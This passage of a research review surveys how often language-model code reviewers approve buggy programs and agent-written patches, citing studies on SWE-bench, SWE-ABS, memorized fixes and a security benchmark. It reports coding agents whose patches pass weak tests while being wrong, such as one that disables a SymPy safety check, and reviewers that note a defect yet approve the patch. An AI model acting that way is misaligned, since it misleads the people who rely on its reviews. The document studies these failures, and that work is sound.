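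The QuixBugs figures are more reliable because the audit confirmed that all 40 programs labeled buggy do have bugs. Mistral approved 16 of them (40%). With so few programs, each approval moves a model's rate by 2.5 points, but label errors cannot explain why three of the five models approved more than a fifth of them.

### Six current reviewers

Farrag tested six reviewers, each from a different company: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. Each judged every audited program with the original three prompts. They approved 1.0% of the buggy programs when asked only for a verdict (about 37 of 3,670 judgments) and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

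One of the QuixBugs programs shows what kind of bug they caught. It computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the function and traced an example. The call with 35 and 21 leads to a call with 14 and 21, which then repeats without end. The model's fix moved the remainder to the second argument, and the repaired function passed the tests.

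Most correct rejections came with an accurate explanation and a working fix. In 99.5% of the 3,643 correct rejections made with the longest prompt, the explanation was judged to have found the planted bug. The judges were models that saw the buggy program, the correct one and the difference between them, which made their job much easier than the reviewer's. These models also passed a check in which half of the explanations blamed an unchanged line, but no person marked the explanations. The evidence for the fixes is firmer, because Farrag ran them. They passed the task's tests in 93.1% of correct rejections, and in 85.1% where the strongest test suites were available.

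The reviewers also rejected a much smaller share of correct programs than in the original study. With corrected labels, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. An approval multiplied the odds that a program was correct by roughly 100, compared with 5 for the older models. These rates left little room for improvement, so when Farrag tried showing reviewers the results of running examples, and using a coding agent as the reviewer, these changes could lower false acceptance by at most about one percentage point.

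It would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to better models. Farrag also scored the new reviewers' answers exactly as Jin and Chen had scored theirs, on the same programs with the same uncorrected labels. This allows a comparison in two stages:

| False acceptance | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original scoring | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| New models, original scoring | 6.8% | 5.6% |
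| New models, audited programs | 1.0% | 0.8% |

For the verdict-only prompt, the drop from 11.5% to 6.8% reflects the new models and how Farrag ran them. The further drop to 1.0% reflects the choice of programs and the scoring. The known mislabeled programs account for only part of this 5.8-point drop, because approving all 28 in MBPP and all four in HumanEval would add about 2.6 points to an average over the three benchmarks. The rest must come from other changes. Farrag also removed the remaining programs that did not compile and added the Java programs, and the original average gave the 40 programs in QuixBugs as much weight as the 533 pairs in MBPP.

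Even the first drop has several possible causes. Farrag did not rerun the older models, and the sampling settings, system prompt and means of access changed along with the reviewers. The versions of Claude and Mistral named in the original paper also differ from those in its released code.

The audit left the buggy programs in QuixBugs unchanged, so results on them can show whether the reviewers themselves improved. With the verdict-only prompt, the five older models approved 21% of these programs on average. The new reviewers made about 37 false acceptances in total. Even if all of those were on QuixBugs, the new reviewers would have approved only about 15% of its buggy programs, and the real figure is almost certainly much lower. Bad labels cannot explain this drop, but the changes in settings might explain some of it.

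### Natural bugs in hardware code

Mahmud's Verilog modules are a useful comparison because most of their bugs were natural. Eleven of the twelve reviewers each approved at most four of the 114 buggy modules (3.5%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash approved none. Llama 3.3 70B approved 26.3%. With so few modules, a reviewer that approved none could still have a true approval rate of about 3% for buggy modules, so the study cannot rank the eleven reviewers other than Llama on this measure.

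The reviewers differed much more in how often they rejected correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 each approved four buggy modules, but Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct ones and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Approval by Haiku multiplies the odds that a module is correct by 28, and approval by GPT-5.4 multiplies them by 20, but an engineer using GPT-5.4 would waste more time on good code. A reviewer's stated confidence would not always help identify its wrong verdicts. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence in its verdicts on 224 of 228 modules, and about a fifth of those verdicts were wrong.

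These results are very different from those of Crupi and colleagues, who also used natural bugs and found false acceptance rates of 35% and 50% for their best reviewer. One reason is that Mahmud tested newer models. Another is that Mahmud's modules were self-contained, and tasks with incomplete or contradictory specifications were removed. A typical module had 22 lines of code and a 132-word specification. By contrast, many of the CoderEval functions relied on code the reviewer could not see, and some had vague requirements.

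Approval rates may also depend on the source of the bugs. The natural bugs in Mahmud's set came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are much weaker at programming than the models that write most code now. Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Choosing between a correct program and a wrong one

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this point from harder problems. They collected solutions to programming contest tasks from several strong models of the time. Each item paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed, and the reviewer had to pick the correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The reviewer knew that one program was better and could not approve both, so the results are not false acceptance rates.

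On 2,103 such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58%. Models that reason at length before answering were clearly more accurate than those that do not, and a reasoning model with only 8 billion parameters outperformed specially trained judges with 70 billion. For some reviewers, accuracy changed by as much as 14 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two programs, so their answers did not depend only on whether the code was correct.

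Scores also varied with the model that wrote the code. Twelve reviewers averaged 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is consistent with better programmers making subtler mistakes, but does not prove it. The test included a problem only if the same model had both succeeded and failed at it, so pairs from a better programmer also tend to involve harder problems.

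A smaller experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to ordinary review. Ten open models scored programs one at a time, from 1 to 5. In 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the model, the correct and the wrong program got the same score. QwQ-32B, one of the better reviewers, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, gave equal scores in 47% and scored the wrong program higher in 7%. A review gate that approved every program above a fixed score would misjudge at least one program in every tied pair, because it would have to approve both or reject both. It would also misjudge at least one whenever the wrong program scored higher. For QwQ-32B, these two cases make up 54% of pairs, whatever the passing score. These models are now old, and a five-point scale may suit a yes-or-no question badly. But the experiment shows that a reviewer can be good at picking the better of two programs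 and still be poor at judging a single program, which is what a review gate requires.

### How far the low rates carry

The 1% figure comes from short, standalone functions, most of which contain one planted bug. The reviewer can see all the relevant code, and all but one small part of it is correct.

The tasks are also well known. HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021 and QuixBugs from 2017, so current models were probably trained on many of the solutions. A reviewer that has memorized a correct solution can find a bug just by comparing the program with it. Mahmud found possible evidence of this in Verilog, where reviewers did better on modules from an established benchmark, whose solutions may be in their training data, than on modules from a newer one. However, the newer modules were also longer.

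Approval rates are higher for complete contest programs with natural bugs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used submissions to an online judge, a website that runs programmers' solutions against hidden tests. The standard tests had caught 479 of the programs. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 15% of these, and the best reviewer in the comparison approved 8%. Another 1,046 programs had passed the standard tests, but other users later found inputs that broke them. Opus 4.8 approved 24% of these, and the best reviewer approved 10%.

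Every program in both groups was wrong, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers reject correct programs. This can make a weak reviewer look good. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model approved only about 13% of the wrong programs in each group. But on a second benchmark, where a third of the programs were correct, it gave the right verdict 66% of the time on easier problems and 65% on harder ones, slightly below the 67% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

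In most of the studies of short functions, the tests already catch the wrong programs, but reviewers in practice need to catch the bugs that a team's tests missed. Reviewers approve a far larger share of the wrong patches that coding agents write for real projects than of wrong short functions.

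## How often do reviewers approve patches that pass weak tests but are wrong?

Shen and colleagues had current models review patches that coding agents had written for a real project, and the models approved between 45% and 78% of the wrong ones. One of those models, Claude Haiku 5.5, was also among the six reviewers that approved only about 1% of wrong short functions in an earlier experiment. Every patch in Shen's experiment had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, so the wrong ones were the kind of mistake that review is supposed to catch when tests don't. Such patches are hard to label, and some of those counted as wrong may be acceptable.

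### How a wrong patch passes

The patches came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from popular Python projects. Each task gives an agent an issue (a bug report or change request) and the code from before the developers resolved it. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers wrote with their own fix. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and must pass on the patched code, and others check that existing features still work.

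Developers write such tests to confirm that their own fix works, and they can't foresee every wrong fix someone else might try. The benchmark also runs only the test files the developers changed for that fix, so a patch can break behavior tested in another file and still count as a success.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When users switched off automatic evaluation and created a point, SymPy rejected its coordinates as imaginary even though they were real. The official fix corrected the faulty check, but an agent's patch only made SymPy skip it whenever evaluation is off.

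The patch passes because points with real coordinates now work. But with evaluation off, SymPy also accepts points that have an imaginary coordinate, which the check was meant to prevent.

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches from three agents. When they ran all the developers' tests instead of the selected files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a model write tests that either the official fix or the agent's patch would pass, but not both, and found such tests for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference in behavior doesn't prove an error, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of such studies, reports that they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 even with the official fix and a test showing the difference.

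### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, built stronger tests for all 500 tasks, mostly by prompting GPT-5. Their method has two stages.

The first looks for code that the existing tests never run. The model reads the issue, the official fix and the existing tests, and writes new tests that include unusual cases. It then loosens any new test that depends on an incidental detail of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message. A separate program finds lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them within the same function or class, and the model writes more tests for any of them that no test has run.

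A test can run a line without checking the result, so the second stage looks for weaknesses in the tests. The model writes altered versions of the official fix that pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the official fix. If a version that behaves differently passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent version fails, the tests are too strict, and the model loosens them.

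One of the new tests concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which it does through an environment variable. Python accepts only text in environment variables, so the official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but passed the original tests, which used only text passwords. All 25 fail the new test, which uses a password of another type. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but a reviewer who had read only the issue might reasonably disagree, because the issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

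The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, scores fell by a similar amount, so harder tasks do not seem to have better tests. Agents have since improved on the original benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 18 models passed between 64.0% and 89.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

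Before calculating these results, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for every task and found 53 tasks with tests that still depended on details of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks would lower the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total, so those tasks account for a sizable minority of the rejections. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by cause, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Because they assigned every patch a type of error, this analysis doesn't show how many of the rejected patches were acceptable.

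Human reviewers also reject many patches that pass tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 agent-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. The maintainers were strict, approving only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written patches that passed the benchmark. Some rejections were for poor style, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many patches were wrong. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that an expert found more than 60% of the best agent's passing patches to the LLVM compiler invalid.

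### Three models at three levels of effort

Shen and colleagues used the SWE-ABS tests to find wrong patches for Django that the benchmark had counted as successes. After rechecking the labels, they had 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones, covering 68 issues. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons, runs and writes before it answers.

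The reviewers could run code but had no internet access. They could not see the official fix, the benchmark's tests, the strengthened tests or any message from the agent that wrote the patch.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
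| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Fifteen reviews by the two smaller models ended without a readable verdict, and the table counts those as rejections.

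At every setting, reviewers approved a far larger share of the wrong patches than the share of correct patches they rejected. Approval by Opus at high effort roughly doubled the odds that a patch was correct. On short functions, approval by the newer reviewers multiplied those odds by about 100.

The researchers preregistered only the Opus part of the experiment, publicly filing their predictions and analysis plan before the reviews began. They predicted that Opus would approve fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, that it would do at most 15 percentage points worse at medium than at high, and that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high. The first two predictions held. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it had approved at low effort, and approved one that it had rejected at low effort. Its verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only three wrong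 patches. The third prediction failed because medium effort cost only about 20% less.

The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory, as are nearly all the findings about why reviewers approved or rejected particular patches. Correcting the labels after the reviews were in also departed from the plan. With the original labels, Opus approved 72% of the wrong patches at low effort and 55% at both medium and high effort, and the outcomes of the three predictions were the same.

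Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses model reviews to gate code changes, and Zhang belongs to the same project. However, the main result, that none of the nine settings makes a strong gate, is unfavorable to such a product, and most of the data are public. A larger concern is that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, drafted the paper and did much of the classification of reviews described below.

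Both models caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but Opus gained little beyond medium. Going from low to medium, Opus caught 11 more, at about 41 cents per extra catch. Going from medium to high, it caught one more, for $2.30. Haiku caught eight more at medium and another seven at high, at a few cents or less per extra catch, though at medium it also rejected five more correct patches than at low. Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and approved the patch every time, and six of those patches were wrong.

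The models also tended to miss the same patches. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, including 22 that Opus also rejected. The patch explained far more of the variation in catches than the model or effort setting did.

Being able to run code did not solve the problem, perhaps because the tests a reviewer writes reflect its own reading of the issue. An experiment by Wu and colleagues with older models shows how this can happen. Of the patches that passed tests a model had written from the issue, 22% failed the benchmark's hidden tests in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs and 33% in the GPT-4o runs.

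### Noticing a defect and approving the patch anyway

Reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times across the nine settings. In 111 of these approvals, the review described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it partly described the defect. By a broader count, 163 of the approvals raised a specific concern about how the code would behave, whether or not it was the actual defect, and only 106 raised no concern at all.

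In those 111 cases, the reviewer found the problem but decided it should not block the patch. The instructions allowed this because only an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered counted against a patch, and a reviewer could decide that the issue didn't cover some unusual input.

The reviewers rejected wrong patches 205 times and named the relevant defect in 146 of those reviews. They also named it in 111 reviews that approved the patch. In total, 257 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches (52%) named the defect, but only 29% both named it and rejected the patch.

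Extra effort seems to have helped mostly by getting the models to notice more defects, and less by making them likelier to reject a patch once they had noticed its defect. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have worked partly by changing the decision to approve or reject, and say that they can't separate the two effects with their data. But adding up their counts for approvals and rejections shows that Opus named the defect in 23 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and in 36 at high effort. Sonnet went from 25 to 34 and Haiku from 21 to 33. Among the patches whose defect a model had named, the share that it rejected rose by about 10 percentage points for each model.

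The researchers classified the feedback only in approvals of wrong patches, so the study can't show how many correct patches a team would reject if it tried to fix this by blocking any patch whose review mentions a functional concern. If reviewers attach similar concerns to most correct patches, the rule would reject those too. No person checked the classifications. Two Claude models made them independently, and a third run of Claude settled most of their disagreements.

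### Were the patches really wrong?

The reviewers' decisions look much better if the strengthened tests demand more than the issues do. After the Opus reviews, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge, for each wrong patch, whether the issue required the behavior that the failing test checked. It judged that the issue clearly required the behavior for only 6 of the 55 patches and didn't require it for 32, while the answer was unclear for 14. The remaining three patches passed every test, but the researchers had relabeled them as wrong because, for each, they knew of an input that the official fix handled and the patch didn't.

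In six cases, the issue clearly required the tested behavior. Of these six patches, Opus approved two at low effort and one each at medium and high. Sonnet approved one at every effort level. Haiku approved five at low effort, three at medium and two at high. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers approved 31% of the time in these cases, 56% when it was unclear whether the issue required the tested behavior, and 65% when it did not. One would expect this order if many of the approvals were defensible.

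Six patches are too few to give a useful error rate. One approval out of six is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the true rate could be low, or it could exceed the headline figure for Opus. Pooling the nine settings gives 54 reviews, but they cover the same six patches, so one unusually hard or easy patch would affect every setting. A single model did the classification, and it had been given the study's overall results but not the verdicts on individual patches.

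A more informative check drops the 32 disputed patches and keeps the other 23. Even on this more generous count, the best setting, Opus at high effort, approved 8 of the wrong patches (35%), and Haiku at low effort approved 17 (74%). However, with only 23 patches, it is no longer clear that high effort beats low in any of the three models.

If the 32 disputed patches are correct, the reviewers were wrong to reject any of them. Opus at high effort rejected 15. With its two other false rejections, it would have wrongly rejected 17 of 67 correct patches, or 25% instead of 6%. Extra effort would also look less worthwhile, because going from low to high effort would have led Opus to catch five more wrong patches but reject seven more correct ones. Overly strict tests would thus make the reviewers' false-rejection rate look lower and their false-approval rate look higher.

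The 32 patches may not all be correct, though. People who write issues leave out much that any maintainer would expect, such as not breaking a feature that already works. The SymPy patch that disabled a safety check is wrong even if nobody wrote in the issue that SymPy should keep rejecting imaginary coordinates. The Django password case is harder to judge. The 27 rejections of correct patches are similarly hard to judge. The models classified 18 of them as cases where the reviewer had found a real defect that the official fix shares. The benchmark has to count those patches as correct, but a maintainer might have found the warning useful.

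Running code is a more reliable way to settle such disputes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training agents. For each test suspected of being too strict, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the official fix in the disputed detail. The researchers accepted the suspicion only if the tests rejected that patch, and they could then repair the task by adding the missing requirement to the issue. The same procedure on the 32 Django patches would show which of the tests are unfair, though people would still have to agree on what each issue requires.

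### Remembering the official fix

SWE-bench Verified tasks are public and predate 2024, so current models have probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Shen and colleagues found that familiarity with the fixes was associated with worse reviewing by Opus, the only model they tested for this. In contrast, memorized solutions may have helped the reviewers of short functions.

The researchers measured Opus's memory of the official fixes in two ways. First, language models read the 270 Opus reviews and flagged 107 in which memory of the official fix was decisive in the reasoning or appeared in the final reasons. Opus approved 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in the flagged reviews and 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. Second, the researchers gave Opus only the text of each issue, asked it to write the official fix, and counted how many of the fix's changed lines it reproduced, excluding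 lines that already appeared in the issue. Opus reproduced all of the remaining lines for 38 of 67 issues.

| Effort | Wrong patches approved, fix fully recalled (28 patches) | Wrong patches approved, fix partly recalled (26 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

One explanation is that Opus compares the patch with the fix it remembers and approves it because the two look alike, without checking where they differ. Another is that the agents that wrote the patches remembered the same fixes, so their mistakes on those issues would be small departures from a correct solution, which any reviewer would find hard to spot. The issues might also differ in difficulty for some unrelated reason. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its groups are not very stable, since a second round of the recall test moved nine of the 67 issues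 from one group to the other.

The result makes it harder to apply these rates to private code, whose fixes no model can have memorized. If memorized fixes lead reviewers to approve patches carelessly, reviewers may do better on private code.

### Reviewers that can only read the patch

A larger study with different reviewers also found high rates of false acceptance. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues from 35 versions of a simple coding agent, each running a different model or configuration. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether each patch resolved its issue. They were given only the project's name, the issue and the patch, and they could not run anything.

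In this study, a patch counted as wrong if it failed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so the labels don't depend on SWE-ABS. For the median agent of the 35, GPT-6 Sol approved 40% of the failed patches, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each approved about 66%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected a larger share of the successful patches (22%) than GPT-5 mini (13%) or Gemini (10%).

Patches that fail the decisive tests still need a reviewer, because the developers wrote those tests together with their fix, and a team reviewing a patch for a new issue would not have them yet. Existing tests would catch some of the failures, and the reviewer would have to catch the rest.

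Li also checked how much mislabeling might matter. GPT-5.5, with access to the official fix and the tests, re-examined 175 failed patches that at least two reviewers had approved, and disputed the "failed" label for 41 of them (23%). Adjusting for such disputes lowered the average false acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points. This is weaker evidence than a check by people, since GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the reviewers. But it suggests that unfair tests explain only a small part of the false acceptance in this study, whereas they might explain a large part in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

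Both studies found false acceptance rates of 40% or more for strong reviewers, but they do not show that running code is useless. Shen and colleagues used patches that had already passed a round of testing, unlike Li's, so Shen's reviewers faced mistakes that were harder to catch.

Approval rates for failed patches in Li's study varied widely around the medians, depending on which agent wrote the patch. GPT-6 Sol's rate ranged from 2% for one agent to 69% for another. Reviewers approved a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents, even among patches for the same issue. The gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents was 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. The same pattern appeared in patches from eight versions of OpenHands, a different coding agent. Reviewers were also more likely to approve a failed patch when few other agents had solved the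 issue. A team that measures its reviewer on one agent's patches and then switches to a better agent should therefore expect the false acceptance rate to rise, even though the share of wrong patches may fall.

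## Which kinds of bug do reviewers miss?

A false acceptance rate averages over bugs that require different knowledge to detect. A reviewer can often spot a missing null check (a test that a value exists before the code uses it) or an off-by-one error (a count that stops one place early or late) by reading a few lines, without knowing what the program is for. To notice a logic error, the reviewer has to know what the program should do. To notice that a changed function breaks one of its callers, the reviewer has to read code outside the change. Some code is wrong only because it breaks a business or project rule that appears in neither the code nor the request.

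Most studies sort bugs by form, such as memory errors or logic errors. A bug's form doesn't reliably show what a reviewer needs to know to catch it, since even a missing null check may be a bug only because of a condition set in another file.

### Familiar patterns in a few lines

Recent models seldom miss textbook bugs. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one in each of five short Python functions. The bugs included an off-by-one error in pagination and a mistake in the leap-year rule for centuries. Claude reviewed each function five times without a specification and found the bug in all 25 reviews. Farrag's reviewers did about as well on short functions with a written requirement.

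Small models do much worse, even on familiar patterns. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (Ilić Vulićević, 2026) tested two models that run on a laptop. Each model was given 349 functions with real bugs from well-known Python projects, one at a time.

| Bug category | Number of bugs | Llama 3.2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null check | 79 | 59% | 61% |
| Return value | 78 | 51% | 51% |
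| Conditional logic | 55 | 40% | 36% |
| Indexing | 44 | 36% | 48% |
| Error handling | 16 | 50% | 63% |
| Other or complex | 60 | 22% | 17% |

The other 17 bugs belong to three categories too small to compare. These figures cover only small models, and they are rough even for those. The prompt stated that each function contained a bug. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained at least one word that the fix had added, which may favor some categories. The fix for a missing null check often adds little besides the word `None`, so if the program counted that word, an answer could be marked correct for mentioning it in passing.

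Larger models also find missing checks most easily. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,269 pull requests that had gone through several rounds of review. On average, the models identified 55.8% of missing checks, 49.9% of logic defects, 44.6% of interface defects and 40.7% of defects involving outside systems or libraries. These rates probably overstate what the models would find unaided, because they could read the earlier review discussion, where someone may already have described the defect. Rates varied more by model than by category. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 65% of logic defects, while Kimi K2 identified 42%.

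### Work that a patch leaves out

Missing functionality is hard to see because a patch shows only what its author changed. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks, 101 of which failed the official tests. In 76 of those failures, the agent changed the code but left out something necessary, such as a branch or a check.

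In one example, the issue was whether Django's `isnull` filter should reject values other than true and false. The agent added a test and a guard that rejects anything "not in (True, False)". The guard looks complete, but it still accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

The researchers first tested reviewers on nine patches with omissions, showing them only the patch as evidence of what the agent had done. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. In a more controlled test, the researchers deleted one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama caught 7%. When the researchers named the missing piece, both models caught every omission. The models could therefore recognize an omission once someone had pointed it out, but a reviewer's job is mostly to find such problems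 unaided.

Prompting a reviewer to look for gaps can make it reject most patches, whether or not they are defective. When GPT-4.1 received an organized summary of each real patch, including unverified suggestions of what might be missing, it caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

These reviewers are old or small, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Pereira and colleagues labeled only seven of their 174 known defects as problems with requirements or features, and they drew no conclusion from so few cases. GPT-5.2 found none of the seven, and GPT-5-mini found one at best. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a comparison with only eight known defects. The model reviewers concentrated on runtime errors and security and missed gaps between the work and its specification.

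### Vulnerabilities in nine large projects

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results on bugs that depend on surrounding code. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 changes that left security flaws in nine widely used software projects written in C, C++ or Rust. These include the Firefox browser, the SQLite database and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8.

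Earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly created a vulnerable change by reversing a later fix, which makes the faulty lines the main part of the diff. SecPRBench instead uses the original change, including any unrelated edits. A typical change touches four files and 173 lines.

The researchers started from bug fixes made between January 2025 and June 2026, and an agent traced each bug back to the change that had introduced it. Such tracing is unreliable, so wherever possible they ran an input that triggers the bug on three versions of the code: before the change, after it, and after it with the fix added. The failure had to appear only in the second version. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases. People judged the other 48, including seven in which the change was a failed attempt to fix an existing bug.

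Each reviewer received the change, its commit message and a copy of the repository, with instructions to look for security problems. It had no access to the project's history or the web. The researchers counted a flaw as found only if the reviewer explained its cause.

| Reviewer | All flaws (265) | Memory safety (125) | Integer overflow (44) | Logic errors (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
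| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 63.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 45.5% | 43.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 45.5% | 44.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 18.6% |
| Average | 63.3% | 73.1% | 62.8% | 51.5% |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. These figures measure bug recall, and the study did not track how many false alarms the reviewers raised.

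Every model found a larger share of memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of a buffer, than of logic errors. This may be because such a read is wrong in any program, whereas a reviewer can recognize a logic error only by working out what the particular program should do.

Part of the gap comes from V8, which supplied about a third of the logic errors and was the hardest project overall, with average recall of 45.2%. Outside V8, every reviewer still found a smaller share of logic errors than of memory-safety flaws. The differences ranged from 4 to 22 percentage points, and several are too small to be statistically clear.

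The gap between detection rates for memory-safety flaws and logic errors also narrows as models improve. With the same tools and effort setting, GPT-6 Sol found 12.8 percentage points more of the memory-safety flaws and 24.4 points more of the logic errors than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, including 13 logic errors. If the models had made their mistakes independently, all eight would have missed fewer than one flaw in common. Some of these flaws may be very hard to find, but the grading criteria for them may also be too demanding.

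Concurrency bugs, in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time, are the largest gap in this research. SecPRBench has only ten. The models found between zero and six of them, while a security-focused tool built on Opus 5.5 found all ten. Ten cases are too few to show whether concurrency bugs are especially hard to find. In one of them, Firefox could write to a piece of text while another part of the program was reading it. A test run executed that code without reporting an error, so ordinary tests could easily miss the bug too. Pereira and colleagues have a category for concurrency, but none of their 174 known defects belongs to it, and Zheng and colleagues have no such category.

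### One index with two meanings

One SecPRBench case comes from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. WebAssembly modules keep references, for example to functions, in numbered tables. A module can define its own tables and import others, so there are two ways to number them. A module-level index counts all the tables, while a defined-table index counts only those the module defines.

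The change under review made the function that fills a table take a defined-table index, but Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, still passed a module-level index. The code in Winch had not been edited, so it did not appear in the diff.

Suppose a module imports one table and defines two. One numbering covers all three tables: the imported table is 0, and the defined tables are 1 and 2. Another covers only the defined tables, which are 0 and 1. If the module's code tries to fill the imported table, Winch passes 0 from the first numbering, but the function uses the second, so it fills the first defined table instead.

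A reviewer might warn that the index in the call could be out of bounds. SecPRBench gives no credit for that warning, because in this example 0 is a valid index under both numbering schemes. A developer could add a bounds check that always passes and still have the vulnerability. To earn credit, a reviewer has to explain that the mismatch between the two kinds of index leads to an access on the wrong table, but it doesn't have to show how an attacker could escape the sandbox.

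Before grading each report, the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby. It then checked whether any finding met them and whether the flaw was present in the reviewed code. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models under test, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the reports too. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of the nonempty reports on vulnerable changes. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Opus in 21.

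### The right file and the wrong flaw

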